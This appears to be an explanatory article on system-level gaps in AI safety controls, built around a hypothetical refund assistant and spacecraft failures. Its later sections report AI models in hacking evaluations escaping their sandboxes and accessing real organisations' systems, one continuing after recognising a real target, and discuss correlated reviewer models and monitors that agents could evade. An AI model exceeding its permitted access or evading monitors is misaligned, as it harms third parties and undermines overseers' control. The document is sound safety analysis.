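# System-level gaps in AI governance: safety risks that no single technical control addresses

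## Controls, residual risk and what falls between them

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and company practices that governments and organisations use to keep artificial intelligence within acceptable limits. Much of the daily work involves controls, the safeguards that a developer or operator puts around an AI product. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, restrict what the software may do unsupervised, ask a person to approve large actions and monitor the logs. An update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that by late 2025 developers were combining such safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring so that the failure of any one would do limited damage. It also reported that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when they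 had ten attempts.

Engineers usually design and test each of these safeguards for one part of the product, which makes it a component-level control. Some hazards involve more than one part. A system-level gap is an identified hazard that no control in the system is designed to prevent or contain on its own.

### Models and systems

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output, and an AI system is what people use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the European Union's wording that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. For safety work, the system also has to include the model's prompts, tools, permissions and data, the safeguards around it, the people who operate it and the setting in which they do so. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023),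 a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, comes close to this definition by tracing AI risks partly to who operates a system, what other AI systems it interacts with and the social context of its use.

Specialists lose track of the boundary too. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) for the claim that a model lacked the ability to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no description of the system in it. The external reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its long-term memory, tools, guardrails and scaffolds (software that lets a model work through a task in steps). The distinction matters because evidence about a bare language model may not carry over to the same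 model with memory and tools.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, an online retailer runs a refund assistant that is built on a language model and handles 4,000 chats a day. The assistant's developer has trained the model to refuse improper requests. An input filter screens customers' messages for attempts at manipulation, and an output filter screens the replies for private data. The assistant can pay up to 100 dollars per refund without approval, and a member of staff must approve any larger refund. Overnight, a monitor checks the day's logs one chat at a time and flags suspicious chats for staff to review in the morning.

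That makes six controls, and it looks like a careful design. Whether it is one depends on what the retailer is trying to avoid.

### Losses, hazards and risk

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sets out the usual order of work in safety engineering: identify the hazards; assess, control and monitor the risk from them; set an acceptable level of risk; and document the result. The work starts from a loss, which is an outcome that the people responsible for the system, or those affected by it, regard as unacceptable. The retailer's losses would include money paid to fraudsters and the exposure of customers' data. For customers, a valid refund that never arrives is also a loss.

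The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to the hazard-analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with worst-case conditions outside the system. In its example of a nuclear power plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's engineers don't control. This definition keeps attention on what designers can change and rules out the common mistake of listing broken parts as hazards. For example, it is a hazard if the assistant's replies disclose one customer's details to another, whatever the reason, and a failed output filter is one possible cause.

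*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists eight hazards of this form for an AI deployment. Three of them are that the system has technical permissions beyond what its task requires, that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy, and that operations move faster than the people and tools overseeing them can detect trouble and intervene. The refund assistant has the last problem to some extent by design, because it pays refunds all day and the monitor runs at night.

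Other writers use "hazard" differently. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as "any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm", which would make a fraudster's message a hazard in itself. Under Leveson and Thomas's definition, the message is part of the environment, and the hazard is an assistant that acts on it. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a governance framework for AI agents, reserve the word for the impact that follows a failure, which is closer to what Leveson and Thomas call a loss. Defining a hazard as a system state is the most useful approach for finding gaps, because a designer can prevent that state before anyone is hurt.

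Assessors judge risk by the probability that a hazard becomes reality and by its severity (Khlaaf, 2023, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*). Inherent risk is the level before any controls, and residual risk is the level that remains with the controls in place. Suppose 20 chats a day each carry a hidden instruction meant to extract an undeserved refund of 80 dollars. If every attempt succeeded, the retailer would lose 1,600 dollars a day, which is the inherent risk. If refusal training and the input filter together stop 18 of the 20, the residual risk is 160 dollars a day.

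Inherent risk is harder to measure for AI than for a factory because one of the controls is inside the model. Nobody can remove refusal training from a finished model the way an engineer removes a guard rail. Some researchers get closer by testing "helpful-only" versions, which lack refusal-based safeguards. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities, describes this practice as a way to make evaluations less likely to underestimate the worst case. A retailer that rents its model from a developer will rarely have such a version to test.

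### What remains when the controls are in place

NIST's general definition of residual risk, borrowed from an international risk vocabulary, is "risk remaining after risk treatment". The framework also asks organisations to document negative residual risks for buyers and end users, and there it defines them more specifically as "the sum of all unmitigated risks".

The word "sum" is convenient for a manager who wants one figure, but it throws together remainders that call for different work.

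Most obviously, a control can cover a hazard imperfectly. The two hidden instructions a day that get past refusal training and the filter are a residual risk of this kind. Somebody designed a safeguard for the problem and it works most of the time, so the response is to improve it or add another to catch what it misses. Khoo and colleagues give the typical example of a filter against prompt injection (instructions smuggled into the text that a model reads), which may miss new attacks because its developers trained it on old ones.

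A system-level gap exists when no control is designed to address a hazard, so the residual risk is roughly equal to the inherent risk. Improving the filters will not help. The team has to design something new, rearrange responsibilities, drop a feature, or accept the hazard and say so. Khoo and colleagues point towards this category when they list the weaknesses of individual controls separately from "combinatorial risks", which arise when two or more capabilities interact.

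Organisations also face hazards that nobody has listed. NIST asks them to look regularly for unanticipated and emergent risks, and to have procedures for responding to a previously unknown risk once someone identifies it. It can hardly ask for more, because no team can assign a control, an owner or a number to a hazard it has not thought of. An unlisted hazard may become a system-level gap when somebody writes it down, so a team that searches harder will report more gaps than one that does not, even if their systems are identical.

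A gap can be tolerable. Khoo and colleagues apply their framework to a hypothetical research assistant and find 38 applicable risks. After the team scores each risk for impact and likelihood against the organisation's thresholds, 10 require controls, and the framework supplies 17 for them. The team selects no controls specifically for the other 28, though some of the 17 may also address them because controls overlap. Leaving the rest without controls can be sensible if someone made that decision and can find it later. A gap register, a maintained list of known gaps, keeps such decisions on record.

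### The gap as a set

A little set notation makes the idea exact. Let H be the set of hazards that the team has identified, and number the controls from 1 to n. Let C₁ be the subset of H that control 1 covers by design, C₂ the subset that control 2 covers, and so on up to Cₙ. The gap set G is everything in H that lies in none of those subsets:

G = H − (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ)

For the refund assistant, a short list of hazards might look like this.

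| Hazard | Controls that cover it by design |
|---|---|
| h₁: a single refund above 100 dollars goes out without a person's decision | cap, human approval |
| h₂: the assistant acts on instructions hidden in a customer's message | refusal training, input filter, overnight monitor |
| h₃: a reply discloses another customer's details | output filter, overnight monitor |
| h₄: refunds of 100 dollars or less add up faster than anyone checks the total | none |
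| h₅: customers with valid claims go without their refund | none |

The gap set is {h₄, h₅}. On an ordinary day h₄ does no harm. But if an organised group of fraudsters targeted the assistant, at one refund per chat, the cap would allow payments of up to 4,000 × 100 = 400,000 dollars before the monitor checked its first log. h₅ is easier to overlook. All six controls restrain the assistant, and none is designed to catch its wrongful refusals.

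This calculation can mislead in two ways. H contains only the hazards the team wrote down, so the team can shrink G by deleting some from the list. The result also depends on how the hazards are worded. If the team merges h₁ and h₄ into "the assistant pays out too much", the cap appears to cover the merged hazard and the gap disappears from G, even though the retailer's exposure is unchanged. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to begin with no more than about seven to ten broad hazards and to refine them into sub-hazards if needed. That is good advice for starting an analysis, but the refinement is all but necessary when computing a gap set, because broad hazards are easy to mark as covered.

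### Why the formula flatters the system

Even an honest, finely divided list gives too favourable a picture. The formula treats each Cᵢ as known and takes their union. In practice, a team learns what a control covers by testing it alone, so the union is accurate only if each control covers the same risks when it operates alongside the others.

Leveson and Thomas list the conditions that must hold before separate analyses of a system's parts add up to an analysis of the whole. The parts must operate independently and behave the same when examined alone as they do within the system. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and any interactions must be simple enough to examine in pairs. They argue that older electromechanical equipment met these conditions well enough, but that software-heavy systems often do not.

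A small, reasonable design choice can make the refund assistant's controls weaker together than their separate tests suggest. Suppose the input filter deletes suspicious passages and lets the rest of the message through. In its own test, it removes nearly every hidden instruction. In a separate test, staff who see complete chats spot most of the fraudulent requests for large refunds. When the two controls are combined, staff receive chats from which the filter has already deleted the most telling evidence. The approval step still counts as covering h₁ because a person still decides, but that person now has less evidence than staff had in the test that justified relying on them. If the logs also store only the cleaned text, the monitor lacks that evidence too.

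The tests provided useful evidence, but not enough to support a safety claim. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) defines such a claim as saying that the system will avoid losses in every foreseen state of the system and its environment. (AUC, the area under a curve, is a standard score for how well a classifier separates two classes.) A filter's test score, by contrast, is an average over a sample of messages. The paper calls claims about safe component performance "merely technical artifice" when they come without a context of use. That is right as a warning against adding up test results, but too strong as a general verdict. A filter that misses half of all attacks in isolation is unlikely to do better in service, and it is useful to know that early.

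Spera (2026) supports this mathematically in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, which models an AI system as a set of capabilities with rules about which of them jointly unlock others. The notation cl(A) means everything a system can reach from a starting set A. If the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together unlock a forbidden capability f, then cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, so an agent with either capability alone passes a safety check. But an agent with both can reach f, since cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}. For the retailer, u₁ might be looking up any customer's order and u₂ sending a refund to any card given in the chat. Together they let a stranger collect the refund on someone else's purchase.

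The proof is sound and deliberately tiny, and Spera concedes that security researchers have studied this kind of combination for decades. Of 900 recorded task runs from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This shows that the structure is common in systems that use tools, but it does not measure how often the combination is dangerous. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company with a provisional patent on the method, and its theorem concerns what agents can do, whereas the gap formula concerns what safeguards cover. The theorem is relevant to the formula through H, because a team that lists hazards one component at a time will never include f, which belongs to no single component.

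Assessments of the whole system would catch some of these risks. Singapore AISI describes these assessments as checks on whether a critical system keeps working as intended despite human error, insider threats or component failures, and reports that such audits are not common in AI.

### Compliance gaps

Auditors use the word "gap" in another sense. A compliance gap is a required control that is missing, and an auditor finds one by comparing a list of requirements with what the organisation has. NIST publishes a crosswalk that pairs the outcomes in its framework with controls in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. For instance, it pairs the outcome on policies for third-party AI risks with the standard's controls on suppliers and on allocating responsibilities. If the retailer rents its model and has never written down who is responsible for what, it has a compliance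 gap under that heading. The framework suggests a similar exercise, in which an organisation compares profiles of its current and target practice and plans how to close the difference.

The two kinds of gap can occur independently. The retailer could satisfy every item on such a list and still have nothing that monitors the daily total of small refunds, if no item requires it. It could also lack a required document whose absence affects none of the five hazards.

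Compliance gaps and system-level gaps can overlap where a rule concerns residual risk itself, as some legal duties do. An organisation that follows NIST's framework and knows about h₄ but has not documented it for users falls short of the framework's outcome on negative residual risks, so it has both kinds of gap. Documenting h₄ closes the compliance gap but not the system-level one, so the fraudsters can still collect their 400,000 dollars.

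## How harm can occur while every control works as designed

A loss can occur without any part breaking, although engineers who investigate one usually look for a broken part first. The refund assistant can lose money to small fraudulent refunds, or leave customers unpaid, even when its filters, cap, approval step and monitor all work as intended. Such harm can come from the way parts combine, small errors that add up, slow reactions, tasks that nobody is responsible for, or a system that does exactly what its owner wants.

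### Parts that combine into a hazard

On 3 December 1999 NASA's Mars Polar Lander began its descent to the Martian surface, and nobody heard from it again. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at JPL, which managed the mission, traced the probable cause to the software that controlled when the descent engines switched off.

The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to shut them down. Engineers knew that the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. The mission's system requirements therefore told programmers not to use the sensor data until the lander was near the ground, at a height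 that the project later fixed at 40 metres. The descent then probably went like this:

1. The legs unfolded and at least one sensor gave a false signal. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown, so any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would register.
2. The software stored that result. It was already reading the sensors at this height because engineers had learned on other missions to keep the processor's workload constant.
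3. At 40 metres the software checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position. The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensors passed.
4. The software now had a stored touchdown, a healthy sensor and permission to act, and it shut the engines down. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, when it should have landed at 2.4.

Each of these choices had a good reason. A quick shutdown keeps the lander upright, early sampling keeps the workload steady, and the check at 40 metres excludes broken sensors. The hazard came from the order of the steps. Programmers on the next lander fixed it with one line of code that cleared the stored result.

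Not every part met its specification. JPL's board wrote that the software "was not properly implemented", because its designers had meant it to ignore early signals. But the instruction to ignore the sensor data until 40 metres was lost when engineers turned the system requirements into more detailed software requirements, so the programmers could meet those requirements and still produce the fault. Testing was unlikely to expose the mistake either, since, according to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001), neither the software specification nor the test plans required anyone to check that the lander could withstand brief false signals.

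The board had to infer the cause because the lander sent no data during its descent. It relied partly on later trials with another lander, in which engineers unfolded all three legs twice at Martian temperatures. Both times, at least one leg produced a false signal that lasted long enough to stop the engines. The board had "little doubt" about the cause but could not rule out others.

Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts had identified a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure. They stopped worrying about it after the contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, described how it had designed and tested the software. In the gap formula's notation, the hazard was in H, but the team wrongly counted it as covered.

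Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, compared this loss with four other spacecraft accidents of the late 1990s. She found that in most cases the hardware and software "operated according to their specifications" but their combined behaviour was disastrous. She also warned against the usual remedy of adding backups, because they make a system more complex and have contributed to accidents.

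### When the parts are AI agents

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions with some independence. When several agents work together, one may treat another's mistake as a fact. Khoo and colleagues list such cascading failures as a hazard of agentic systems and note that system-wide risk depends on how developers connect the agents.

Suppose the retailer splits the refund assistant into three agents. One summarises the customer's message, another applies the returns policy to the summary, and the last sends the payment. Each does its job correctly 98% of the time. If their errors are independent and no agent corrects another's, about 94% of chats (0.98³) go right. Around 235 of the day's 4,000 chats would go wrong, compared with 80 for a single agent that is also right 98% of the time. A team that tested each agent separately would see only the 98% scores and might well approve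 all three.

The retailer owns all three of those agents and could test them together, but it can't do that with agents it doesn't own. A customer whose 80-dollar parcel never arrives might ask a personal shopping agent to get the money back. The shopping agent contacts the retailer, whose assistant confirms that the courier has no record of delivery and refunds the 80 dollars. The shopping agent also contacts the customer's bank, whose agent checks the same courier record and reverses the card payment, so the customer gets back 160 dollars.

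The retailer's assistant and the bank's both followed sensible rules, and neither malfunctioned. The problem can arise even if the customer intends no fraud. Testing the retailer's assistant would not reveal it, however many chats the test included, unless the test also included a bank. The two companies could prevent the problem by sharing a record of refunds, which neither can build alone.

### Small errors that add up

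Accumulation needs only one agent. Suppose the refund assistant misreads the returns policy for one type of product and, as a result, wrongly pays 60 dollars in 2% of its chats. The cost is

4,000 × 0.02 × 60 = 4,800 dollars a day,

or about 1.75 million dollars a year. All 80 payments fall below the 100-dollar limit, so none of them reaches human approval. The filters have no manipulation or private data to catch. The overnight monitor checks one chat at a time and finds nothing suspicious in 80 polite conversations.

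The retailer's total loss is the number of chats multiplied by the error rate and the size of each payment. The developer's tests measure the error rate, and 98% accuracy may look like a pass. The cap limits the size of each payment, but nobody has set a limit on the total loss. Lowering the cap to 50 dollars would send these refunds to a member of staff, but it would also send them every valid refund above 50 dollars, and people who approve hundreds of routine payments a day may stop reading them closely.

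An alarm on the daily total would help much less here than against a sudden burst of fraud. If the assistant has made this mistake since its first day, the total the retailer considers normal already includes the extra 4,800 dollars.

Random checks would work better. If staff picked 100 chats a day at random and compared each decision with the policy, they would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one wrongful payment on a given day. They would expect to find about 14 in a week, all involving the same type of product. But the work is dull and duplicates decisions that the retailer bought the assistant to avoid making, so it is easy to cut.

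### Reactions that come too late

Some controls prevent an action, and others respond to it. A control that responds can work perfectly and still be useless if the damage is done first. It succeeds only if

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm),

where the terms on the left are the times needed to notice the problem, choose a response and carry it out, and t(harm) is the time until the loss becomes unacceptable.

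Suppose the retailer's monitor runs nightly at 2 a.m., staff start reading its warnings at 8 a.m., and they need an hour to switch off refunds. Fraudsters who begin just after one check can continue for 31 hours: 24 until the next check, six until staff read the warnings, and one until refunds are off. If every chat in that time yields a 100-dollar refund and chats arrive evenly through the day, the fraudsters collect about 517,000 dollars. The earlier figure of 400,000 dollars counted only the time until the monitor's first check. If the retailer can bear to lose at most 50,000 dollars, t(harm) is three hours.

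Buying a faster monitor would still leave a long delay. With hourly checks, an attack that starts when staff go home at 8 p.m. triggers a warning by 9 p.m., but nobody reads it until 8 a.m. The total is still 13 hours, enough to lose about 217,000 dollars. The retailer also needs someone on duty at night or an automatic shutdown.

The retailer could instead lengthen t(harm), the time before harm occurs, by holding every refund for 48 hours. The original 31-hour response would then be fast enough, but honest customers would have to wait. An automatic daily limit on refunds would act immediately, but it would reduce one of the two gaps in the hazard table while making the other worse, because once the assistant reached the limit, customers with valid claims would get nothing until the next day.

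All of this assumes that the monitor recognises the fraudulent chats. If each one looks ordinary, as the wrongful 60-dollar refunds do, t(detect) has no upper limit.

JPL's board found a response of this kind in the Mars lander's software, though it did not blame the routine for the loss. If the lander received no commands for 24 hours, it was meant to switch to its backup radio receiver. But the software restarted the 24-hour count whenever the lander woke from sleep, and the lander never stayed awake for 24 hours. The timer and the sleep schedule each made sense, but together they kept the timer from ever running out. A separate sequence, due to start a few days after landing, would have forced the switch in some circumstances.

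### Tasks that nobody owns

A Milstar satellite launched in 1999 ended up in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered one wrong constant in the rocket's flight software. Leveson reports that several people each handled part of the process for setting these constants, and that investigators could not find anyone in charge of the whole process. On launch day, nobody was assigned to monitor the software's roll reading, which was zero when it should have reflected the Earth's rotation.

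A similar gap appeared in AI testing in 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that three of the company's Claude models had reached the open internet during tests of their hacking ability and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests were supposed to take place in a closed simulation, and Irregular, an outside evaluation company, provided the environment.

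Anthropic provided the models and the prompt. It ran the models without the filters and monitoring that protect its public products, because it wanted to measure what they could do. The prompt stated that there was no internet access and set no limits on where a model could look for its target. Irregular chose the fictional companies for the models to attack, and one happened to share its name with a real web domain.

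Each of these decisions is defensible if the environment is sealed, but the machines had a live internet connection, and neither company knew. Anthropic says that running models without safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

Neither Anthropic nor its partner confirmed before each test that the connection was closed. Anthropic lists this check, along with watching the logs as the tests ran, among several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also says that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. It attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, but doesn't say which of them should have made the check.

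Later statements assign responsibility slightly differently. A month afterwards, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) located the misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment", which places it on Irregular's side. *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Irregular's own review blamed "human oversight" and maintained that full tests of a model's hacking ability require internet access. If Irregular is right, permanently closing every connection would prevent full tests, so somebody has to decide for each test whether the connection should be open, and then tell the other party.

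An open internet connection can be a problem even when someone has chosen to allow it. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a Claude model that was deliberately given internet access also took unauthorised actions. Someone was responsible for the decision to allow access, and the remaining problem was how the model used it.

The incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. The earliest of the three dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed nothing. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. One of the models had also published a harmful package on a public software registry. The registry's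 automatic control worked and removed the package after roughly an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

The paperwork was at fault, but so was some of the models' behaviour, even though their safety training was still in place. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but another recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system and carried on. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, a reading in which it has an obvious interest. When it published its account, it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Even a model that always stopped on recognising a real system would have been a poor substitute for a closed connection, because it would have had to reach the system first.

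Anthropic has since assigned the missing task. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now verify isolation before every evaluation and monitor the models throughout. Anthropic will still need a way to detect when an evaluator skips the check, or isolation could again go unverified.

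### Harm from intended behaviour

In all the cases so far, the outcome would have surprised someone. A system can also cause harm by doing what its owner asked.

Suppose the retailer wants to discourage fraud and tells the assistant to require a photograph before it refunds damaged goods. Each day 500 customers have valid claims for damage, and 3% of them can't send a photograph because they are blind, have no camera or have already thrown the item away. The assistant applies the rule correctly, and 15 customers a day lose money that the retailer owes them. The assistant would get a perfect score on a test of whether it follows company policy, because the harm comes from the policy itself.

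Some methods for listing risks don't account for harm that occurs while every control works as designed. Khoo and colleagues recommend that every entry in an organisation's risk register involve one of three failures: the agent does not operate as intended, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. The photograph rule involves none of these. Their list of possible harms does include biased decisions, so an organisation could recognise the harm but have no failure to record as its cause. They also suggest keeping only risks supported by academic research or industry cases. This keeps speculation out of the register, but it will tend to exclude harms specific to one company's rules.

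It is fair to say that the retailer's judgement failed, in the ordinary sense, when it wrote the rule. But hazard analysis needs a method that would find the problem, and a search for malfunctions would not. A search that starts from losses is more likely to find it, provided it counts losses to customers as well as to the company.

That condition is easy to neglect because the rule appears in the company's accounts as a saving. If the average unpaid claim is 60 dollars, the rule saves the retailer 900 dollars a day, so it will never set off a spending alarm. The 15 customers might complain, but if their complaints go to the same assistant, it will explain the photograph rule to them again.

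### Why component risks do not add up

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a method for tracking an AI system's risk while it operates. It shows the uses and limits of estimating the risk of each part and adding the results.

They define risk as expected harm. Each possible outcome ω has a probability p(ω) and a harm L(ω), and the system's risk is

R = Σ L(ω) p(ω).

To make this quantity manageable, Banerjee and Raju then divide it among the system's data, hardware and models:

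R ≈ R(D) + R(H) + R(M).

The paper calls its formula a "deliberately restricted first approximation" and acknowledges that the three terms do not represent independent causes. An observer may be unable to work out each term's share from the system's behaviour. The method includes the risk from interactions between components in the three terms, in proportions that depend on how users rate and calibrate them.

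Suppose the refund assistant's order records are sometimes out of date, and the model sometimes relies on a record when it should ask the customer. The outdated records alone would cost the retailer 100 dollars a day, because a model that asked when it should would catch most of the errors. The model's overreliance alone would cost 200 dollars a day, because most of the records it used would be correct. Together, the two faults would cost 1,500 dollars a day, which is 1,200 dollars more than the sum of their separate costs.

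| Condition | Daily loss |
|---|---|
| Out-of-date records, careful model | 100 dollars |
| Accurate records, trusting model | 200 dollars |
| Out-of-date records, trusting model | 1,500 dollars |

A team that tested the parts separately and added the results would predict a loss of 300 dollars and miss the other 1,200. CENTRY avoids this mistake because it estimates risk from the behaviour of the running system, but it still has to divide the 1,200 dollars between the data and the model. If it splits them equally, it assigns 700 dollars in total to the data and 800 to the model.

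Those figures add up correctly, but they are a poor guide to what each repair would save. Accurate records would cut the daily loss from 1,500 dollars to 200, saving 1,300 dollars rather than the 700 one might infer from the figures. Fixing the model instead would save 1,400. The two savings add up to 2,700 dollars, more than the entire loss, because either repair removes the interaction. No division of the 1,500 dollars between the two parts can show both savings correctly.

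The method's three numbers may still help an operator tell whether a running system is getting riskier, provided they move in the right direction. They are much less helpful for finding system-level gaps, because the method doesn't separately list hazards that arise from a combination of components. Several of the mechanisms above, such as an overnight monitor that reports too late or a check that two companies each left to the other, would not fit under the headings of data, hardware or models.

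Banerjee and Raju say that users could add terms for human oversight, external tools, the deployment context and interactions among several AI systems. This would help, but a complete set of interaction terms soon becomes unmanageable. For n parts, the number of combinations of two or more is 2ⁿ − n − 1. Three parts have four combinations, which a team could examine in an afternoon, but the refund assistant's six controls have 57, not counting those that involve the staff, the courier's records or the customer's bank.

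## Why several safeguards can fail at once

Few safeguards catch everything, so developers layer several, and an attack or error does harm only if it gets past all of them. Security specialists call this defence in depth, and the 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* found developers using it. The approach is sound, but people often justify it by multiplying the safeguards' failure rates to get the chance that all of them fail. That calculation is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, and in AI systems they may not.

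### Multiplying the misses

Suppose the retailer puts three layers between a fraudulent message and a payment: the input filter, the model's refusal training and a new reviewer, a second AI model that checks every refund before the money goes out. Suppose also that each layer misses 10% of fraudulent messages. If a miss by one layer makes a miss by the others no more likely, the share that gets past all three is

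0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. Of every 1,000 fraudulent messages, one succeeds.

Reliability engineers learned from machinery to distrust this calculation. A power station with three backup pumps can lose all of them to one flood, or to one mistake that a maintenance crew repeats on each pump. Such an event is a common-cause failure, the failure of several safeguards at once because they share a weakness. Engineers allow for it with the beta-factor model, which splits each layer's misses into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from a cause that all the layers share, and when that cause is present they all miss together. The remaining misses are independent. If q is the miss rate of each layer and n is the number of layers, the joint miss rate is approximately

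P ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

With three layers that each miss 10%, and a common cause behind 5% of each layer's misses, this gives

0.05 × 0.1 + (0.95 × 0.1)³ = 0.005 + 0.00086 ≈ 0.0059,

or 0.59%. About six fraudulent messages in 1,000 now succeed, nearly six times as many as before, and the common cause accounts for five of them.

| Share of each layer's misses with a common cause (β) | Joint miss rate, three layers | Joint miss rate, four layers |
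|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.59% | 0.51% |
| 20% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

A fourth layer helps a lot if the layers fail independently but adds almost nothing if they don't, because no number of layers can bring the joint failure rate below βq. At a β of 5%, the retailer would do better to keep three layers and halve the failures they share, which would cut the joint rate from 0.59% to 0.34%.

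The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause defeats every layer or none, when a real one might defeat two out of three. The 5% is also only an illustration. Engineers can estimate β for pumps from decades of maintenance records, but AI safeguards are too new, and change too often, to have a comparable history. The possibility of a common cause is a reason not to tell the board that the figure is 0.1%, but it is not a reason to avoid using layers, since three layers with a β of 5% still let through 17 times less than one layer would.

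### Why separate tests miss the problem

In every row of that table, each layer misses exactly 10% of fraudulent messages. A team that tests any one layer on 1,000 of them will find about 100 misses, whether β is zero or 50%. With these miss rates, the share of fraudulent messages that gets past all three layers could be anywhere from zero to 10%. It reaches 10% if the layers always miss the same messages.

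To measure the joint rate, the team has to send the same messages through all three layers and record which ones each layer misses. Every layer has to judge every message, including those an earlier layer would have blocked, or the team won't learn how the later layers handle them. The test also has to be large. If the true joint rate is 0.59%, there is about a 56% chance that none of 100 fraudulent test messages will get through, which would make the system look perfect. With 1,000 fraudulent messages, that chance falls to about 0.3%.

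Layers can also fail together without sharing any part at all, if some messages are hard for all of them. Suppose 90% of fraudulent messages are ordinary, and each layer misses 5% of these. The other 10% are subtle, and each layer misses 55% of those. The average miss rate is still 10% per layer. But even if the layers err independently on any given message, the joint rate is

0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ ≈ 0.017,

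or 1.7%, which is 17 times the original figure. Nearly all the successful messages are subtle ones. And fraudsters don't choose their messages at random. If they notice what works and send only subtle messages, about 17% will get past all three layers, more than the average for one layer alone.

### What AI safeguards have in common

If the retailer's reviewer runs on the same base model as the assistant, a message that leads the assistant to accept a false claim has a good chance of misleading the reviewer too. The reviewer may therefore add little protection against such messages, even though the retailer's diagram shows it as a second layer.

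Safeguards can also share infrastructure and credentials. Suppose the refund cap, the filters and the overnight monitor all run under one administrator account. Anyone who obtains its password can raise the cap, switch off the filters and delete the logs. A shared setting can also disable several safeguards without an attacker. If the retailer's programmers have a test mode that turns off both filters and the reviewer, one person who forgets to exit it leaves all three controls off. Shared settings can also move gradually away from their intended values.

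A monitor depends on the agent it watches if the agent can alter the record that the monitor reads. A team can easily overlook this dependence when it buys the monitor separately and the monitor passes tests on complete, accurate records.

### When different models make the same mistakes

One remedy for a shared base model is to use a reviewer model from another developer. This probably helps, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one of the leaderboards, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture tended to make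 more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are, correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This last result is more worrying for the retailer, because a model that reviews another model's work is acting as a judge.

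Neither paper gives a value for β. The 60% figure measures how often two wrong answers match, whereas β concerns how often two safeguards are wrong about the same case. A reviewer that approves a fraudulent refund does the same harm whatever its reason. Exam questions are also a poor stand-in for messages written to deceive. Still, the results make it unreasonable to assume that two models are independent because different companies sell them. The retailer should run both models on the same fraudulent messages and count how many both miss.

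### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises OpenAI's account, and OpenAI published a longer technical report on the same day.

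These agents lacked several protections that customers get when they use an OpenAI model. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests to measure what the models could do. The agents also ran without the instructions that steer the company's public products and the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, but did not run them on these evaluations. Running the models as an internal evaluation therefore left out several safeguards at once, much as the retailer's test mode would.

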